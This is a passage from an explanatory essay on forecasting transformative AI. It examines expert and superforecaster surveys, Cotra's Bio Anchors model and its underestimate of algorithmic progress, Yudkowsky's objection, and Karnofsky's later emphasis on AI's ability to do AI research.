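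That is about nine times lower than their own inputs imply, but the two don't necessarily conflict. The superforecasters made no prediction about how much computation transformative AI needs, and Hadshar thinks they would probably reject Cotra's assumptions. The direct question also defined transformative AI strictly, as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The superforecasters gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence, under a looser definition, by the same date.

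Other answers do contradict each other. The median superforecaster gave a 3% chance that growth would exceed 15% in some year by 2100, but a 3.75% chance that it would by 2070. The experts gave 10% for 2100 and 16% for 2070. So people with excellent forecasting records are also sensitive to wording.

Some of their predictions soon proved wrong. The superforecasters' median prediction for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but estimates of actual spending had passed that by mid-2023. Some participants worked from outdated prices and unknowingly predicted that computing would become more expensive.

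Since June 2025 the institute has also run a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, who answer with far more care than a 12-minute survey allows. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median time spent on each of the first three surveys was 44 minutes, and that participants wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. They still underestimated AI. In a later survey the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after that survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one batch of the problems, as the institute acknowledges in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Later batches could be harder, but the institute thinks the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If lack of thought were the main problem with the earlier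 surveys, this panel should have done better.

### Checking a survey

Summaries of surveys often change the question, so it helps to read the exact wording first. The institute's panel report originally presented 23% as the experts' probability of a "rapid" scenario for AI by 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest match. The institute corrected the report after critics pointed this out, as *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records.

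It also helps to check whether the question was asked in another way. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which two ways of asking about existential risk from AI produced answers that differed by a factor of nearly a million. When two wordings give dates decades apart, a reader should take the whole range as the result. A survey that uses only one wording leaves this range unmeasured.

The forecasts also depend on who answered. In 2023 only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond. They also expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than others did, so a more representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. The gap was much larger in 2016, when respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74. Grace and colleagues found that neither seniority nor citations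 predicted a researcher's date, so fame is a poor guide to whose answer to prefer.

Finally, a group's past accuracy counts for more if its earlier forecasts were about AI, and superforecasters mostly earn the title on geopolitical questions. But even a good record on AI may not show whose long-range forecast to trust. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, collected predictions from 421 people about AI progress over the coming year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 had been about as accurate as those who expected it later.

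## Projecting a measurable cause to a threshold

Karnofsky doesn't trust impressions of AI, or surveys that may only average those impressions, so he would rather forecast from something measurable that helps cause transformative AI. His simplest example is a pan of water that has warmed from 70°F to 150°F without bubbling. Someone with a thermometer who knows that water boils at 212°F can predict when the bubbles will come, even though someone watching only for bubbles would see no progress. If the first 80 degrees took eight minutes of steady heating, the other 62 will take about six.

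Karnofsky adds three larger cases. In January 2020, there were few cases of COVID-19 and nothing felt like a global emergency, but cases were growing exponentially, and some people extrapolated and predicted overflowing hospitals and closed schools. Climate scientists project greenhouse gas emissions and calculate the resulting warming, which gives a hotter forecast for 2100 than extending the temperature record would. Astronomers can estimate when the sun will die even though the days aren't getting colder or darker.

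A forecast like this needs a cause that changes predictably, a known link from the cause to the outcome, and a known threshold. Water meets all three conditions, AI meets them least, and the other cases fall in between.

| Forecast | Cause | Link to the outcome | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water boils | Temperature, rising steadily | Physics and everyday experience | 212°F at sea level |
| Hospitals overflow | Infections, growing exponentially until people change their behaviour | Share of patients who need a bed, estimated from early cases | Number of beds |
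| Climate becomes much hotter | Emissions, which depend partly on policy | Physics of greenhouse gases | No single one, since harm grows with warming |
| Sun burns out | Fuel, used at a rate physicists can calculate | Physics of stars | Exhaustion of the fuel |
| AI becomes transformative | Computation used in training | Conjecture that enough training produces an AI scientist | Conjecture based on brains |

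Training computation has grown fairly regularly, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. People can predict when heated water will boil because they have boiled it many times. But nobody has yet seen an AI become transformative, so no past case shows how much computation that would take, or whether computation alone would be enough.

### Brains as a measuring stick

Cotra's Bio Anchors supplies the missing threshold by comparing AI models with brains. Developers train a model by having it attempt a task a vast number of times and adjusting it as it goes. Each attempt takes more computation if the model is bigger or the task is longer. Cotra therefore needs to know how big a model must be to do the hardest things people do, and how long the tasks it trains on must be.

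To compare a model's size with a brain's, Cotra treats the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, as roughly equivalent to synapses. Karnofsky cites her estimate that a human brain has about 100 trillion synapses. GPT-3, then the largest well-known language model, had 175 billion parameters, fewer than a mouse has synapses. It would have had to grow nearly 600-fold to match a human brain. Cotra assumes a model ten times the size of a human brain, in case artificial networks are less efficient than biological ones.

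The practice tasks are harder to pin down, and the report's technical reviewers found this part the most contentious. A million attempts at labelling a photo are cheap, while a million attempts at a months-long research project are not. But a long task may be a chain of short ones. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can produce an essay by doing that over and over, without ever practising whole essays. If research breaks up in the same way, an AI scientist could be far cheaper to train. (These task lengths describe what a model practises on, whereas METR's time horizon describes what a finished model can do.)

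Karnofsky's most expensive case assumes that a model must train on tasks that take days, weeks or months of thought. He estimated that this would have cost around a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than the world's total wealth. Cotra projects that computing will get cheaper, algorithms will improve and budgets will grow, with developers eventually able to spend a trillion dollars or more on a model. The forecast date is when the budget covers the cost. With a trillion-dollar budget, better chips and algorithms would together have to cut the 2021 cost by a factor of a million.

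Cotra repeats the exercise with several anchors and combines the results. The most extreme anchor assumes that training would have to repeat the work of natural selection, taking as many computations as all animals in history have performed. Even this anchor gives about a 50% chance by 2100. Karnofsky reports the combined forecast as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Other accounts put the median a few years earlier, such as 2052 in the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work*.

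Karnofsky found this the most informative forecast available, but he trusted it less than forecasts of COVID-19 or the climate. It has more uncertain steps than a forecast based on counting infections, and it has not had the decades of expert scrutiny that climate models have had. It also treats computing power as the bottleneck. Transformative AI could arrive later than forecast if developers can afford the computation but find no practical way to give an AI a huge number of attempts at real research. It could arrive sooner if someone finds a much more efficient way to train AI, or if many specialised systems can together replace the one enormous model that the report assumes. Karnofsky suspected that the report's dates were too late, especially because of how it treated task length. He still kept his own forecast close to the report's because he preferred to be conservative about so large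 a claim.

In his later summary post, Karnofsky relies heavily on this one report. He lists only two sources of probabilities for transformative AI, Bio Anchors and the 2016 survey, and the survey's results match his forecast under only one of its wordings. He uses the forecast based on the history of effort in AI, along with studies of economic growth, to judge whether his dates are too wild to believe. One of the growth studies extrapolates from world history and projects explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He gives no formula for combining the sources, but his own forecast is a little more cautious than Cotra's.

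### The growth rate that Cotra got wrong

The cause Cotra projects is "effective compute". Tom Davidson, who extends her model in a later Open Philanthropy report, defines it as a measure that combines computation with the quality of AI algorithms. Using twice as many chips doubles it, and so does using an algorithm that needs half the computation for the same result.

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) checks the projection against a report card on Davidson's model that John Crox published in 2025, using Epoch AI's data. By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to increases of 600-fold and 140,000-fold. Their estimates of spending and chip prices were close. Their large error was in algorithms, which they expected to improve by about 30% a year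 but which improved by about 200%. That error accounts for a factor of 2.3 in their roughly threefold underestimate of annual growth.

Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had halved about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for a system that doesn't exist yet, as they can for a narrow benchmark. This was sensible reasoning, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Halving every 16 months is an improvement of about 68% a year, so her caution explains roughly a third of the error in her estimate of algorithmic progress. The rest came from the AlexNet figure itself. Alexander's explanation is that matching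 AlexNet had become easy, with few improvements left to find, while the frontier had much more room for improvement.

A rough calculation shows what the error does to a date. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude (a factor of a trillion) closes in

12 / log₁₀ g years.

Reaching the threshold would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold growth. Counting from 2020, the faster growth rate moves the projected date from 2042 to 2032, with the same assumption about what transformative AI requires.

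Alexander also gives 3.6 as the measured growth in physical computation alone, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. Crox compared growth of about 12-fold with about 2.5-fold under the original settings of Davidson's model. At 2.5-fold a year, growth of 12 orders of magnitude from 2020 would take 30 years. That gives 2050, which fits Cotra's median much better than 2042 does. The forecasters therefore probably missed by more than Alexander's comparison implies, and by at least a factor of three if Crox's figures are right.

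Faster growth also makes the threshold matter less. If Cotra was wrong by a factor of ten about how much computation transformative AI needs, the date moves by almost two years at 3.6-fold annual growth and by less than one year at 10.7-fold. This helps to explain why the growth rate turned out to matter more than the strange-looking anchors that critics spent so much effort on. Alexander notes that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with practice tasks of hours to days, would hardly have changed the result.

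Even the cause is harder to measure than it sounds. Anyone can in principle count the operations in a training run, but the efficiency of algorithms has to be inferred from how much computation it takes to reach a given level of performance. According to Alexander, the estimate varies by an order of magnitude depending on the task. Effective compute therefore partly reflects capability, something Karnofsky hoped to avoid measuring. It is still a better measure than impressiveness, because researchers can state the task and repeat the measurement.

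The trend also cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about 4-fold a year and OpenAI's about 3-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate, though this covers more than training. If that spending kept growing 4-fold a year, the annual rate would pass $600 billion in 2028 and $2.5 trillion in 2029. Spending will slow unless AI earns extraordinary sums by then. So the 12-year figure is safest as a description of recent growth, and a forecast that reaches into the 2030s needs a separate argument about how the spending would be funded.

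### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), Yudkowsky argued that the comparison with brains is worthless however carefully it is done. He wrote the essay as imaginary conversations with people who had tried it, including the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988, Moravec predicted that supercomputers would match the brain's 10 trillion operations per second by about 2010, and that strong AI would arrive with them. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow because Moravec had the wrong threshold, even though he had projected the cause almost perfectly.

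Yudkowsky thinks this was bound to happen. When AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power is needed at each level of knowledge. Only the first has a usable graph. Engineers will produce AI differently from how evolution produced brains, so they can infer little about the computation needed for one from the computation used in the other. He points out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would forecast AI for the year in which computers can draw 20 watts. He concludes that this sort of reasoning "fails to bind upon reality".

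Cotra's model includes better algorithms by assuming that the computation required for a task halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky doubted that progress works like this. If it did, researchers limited to the methods of 2006 should have been able to match any AI of 2021 by using about 50 times as much computation, and he found that absurd. He thought researchers look for different methods rather than steadily reducing the computation the same method needs, and that over thirty years they would probably find one.

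Yudkowsky's 20-watt comparison goes too far. Extra training computation has repeatedly made models more capable, which extra electricity doesn't do by itself, so Cotra had evidence for part of her link that the wattage forecaster would lack. Yudkowsky's objection to the threshold is stronger. Evidence that larger models perform better doesn't establish that a parameter is equivalent to a synapse, or that a model with ten brains' worth of parameters will do science.

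### Bounds instead of a date

Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of Cotra's Bio Anchors report. Cotra models one crude way of building transformative AI, brute-force training, and doesn't assume that developers will use it. If they find a more efficient way, transformative AI will come sooner. Someone who already expects it soon for unrelated reasons would find nothing in the report to change their mind.

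Karnofsky developed the idea in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. On Cotra's projections, developers could afford some of the largest training runs anyone can imagine needing by 2060, and would have had forty years to solve everything else. Karnofsky would therefore be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He could sympathise with a probability of its arriving by 2060 between 25% and 75%, but not with one outside that range. For 2036, he could sympathise with 40–50%, but not with less than 10% or more than 50%.

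This is a good answer to someone who thinks transformative AI is centuries away. To defend that view, a sceptic who accepts Cotra's projections has to name a specific obstacle that would remain after decades of abundant computing and heavy investment. Karnofsky grants that such obstacles are possible.

But the reply gives no reason to rule out high probabilities for 2036, since an easier route to AI can only bring the date forward. Karnofsky set a 50% ceiling for 2036 because every case he had heard for such an early date needed several uncertain things to go right. A commenter objected that the case against 2036 also needed several uncertain things to go right, since it required every shortcut to fail. Karnofsky asked why the same argument would not have worked in 1970 or 1990. This was a good question in 2021, but effective compute has grown much faster since then, which is the kind of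 difference he was asking for, so this ceiling has held up worst of his limits.

### Who was right?

In 2026, Alexander judged that Cotra had understood the problem unusually well but reached a date about twenty years too late. Progress had come mainly from more computation and better use of it, as she assumed, and no entirely new approach had overturned the trend. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave a date of around 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was sound and one input was wrong. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040.

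Other readers thought the record favoured Yudkowsky. They argued that an estimate built from many guesses works when each guess is off by a factor of about two and the errors partly cancel, but fails when one guess has no connection to reality. They added that averaging several anchors doesn't help if the method of choosing them is wrong. They also pointed to models that "reason" at length before they answer, which improved results without the usual increase in training computation. They saw this as the kind of new route that Yudkowsky had predicted. Alexander accepts that such reasoning caused a visible jump in time horizons around 2024, but considers it too small to count as a new paradigm.

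Neither side has the evidence to settle this. Alexander's case rests partly on the corrected model giving a date that, in his words, "matches the current vibes", and agreement with current opinion is a poor test for a method meant to improve on opinion. The growth of the inputs can be checked against the last six years, but the threshold can't, because the AI in question hasn't arrived. Yudkowsky expected AI to come sooner than Cotra did, either by a new route or because existing methods worked faster than she thought. His position is also hard to test, because he offered few numbers and didn't say how new a route must be. According to Alexander's earlier post, Yudkowsky once gave even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

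The criticism most useful in practice came from people who looked for the input that mattered most. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained early on that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and gave algorithms as an example. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, objected that Cotra had entered key rates as single values instead of ranges. This made the model's forecast look more certain than it was, and the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median that Alexander now considers current. Anyone reading a similar forecast can check for the same fault by changing the growth rates one at a time and seeing how far the date moves.

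### What Karnofsky watches now

In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky suggested tracking AI's ability to do AI research and development to judge how close the most dangerous period is. He chose this measure partly because it is easier to track than the alternatives. To find out whether AI can do robotics research, someone would have to run a large project and try as hard as possible every day to make it succeed, and he thought nobody was doing that. AI companies already make that effort for their own research. He said that AI at the time could not match a good human team at research and development, even with plenty of resources and help.

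Karnofsky gave a 50% chance that once AI researchers were as good as human ones, the next six to twelve months would bring at least as much progress as the previous several years. The case against is that experiments need chips, and a company with a million new researchers would have no more chips than before. Karnofsky replied that companies compete fiercely for a few dozen top researchers, which would make little sense if talent didn't speed up progress. He added that a company with so much talent would reorganise around work that needs less computing.

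This is a change from 2021, when he wanted to project a cause and distrusted trends in capability. The ability to do AI research is both a capability and a cause, because it raises the growth rate of effective compute. A projection at a constant rate therefore gives too late a date, and METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed suggests that this acceleration has begun. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI that could readily do a fifth of them. At 10.7-fold growth a year, that increase takes just under four years. If Karnofsky's faster scenario came true early in that period, most of the increase could happen within a year. But his 50% applies only after AI can match human researchers, so it can't be used to date the start of that year.
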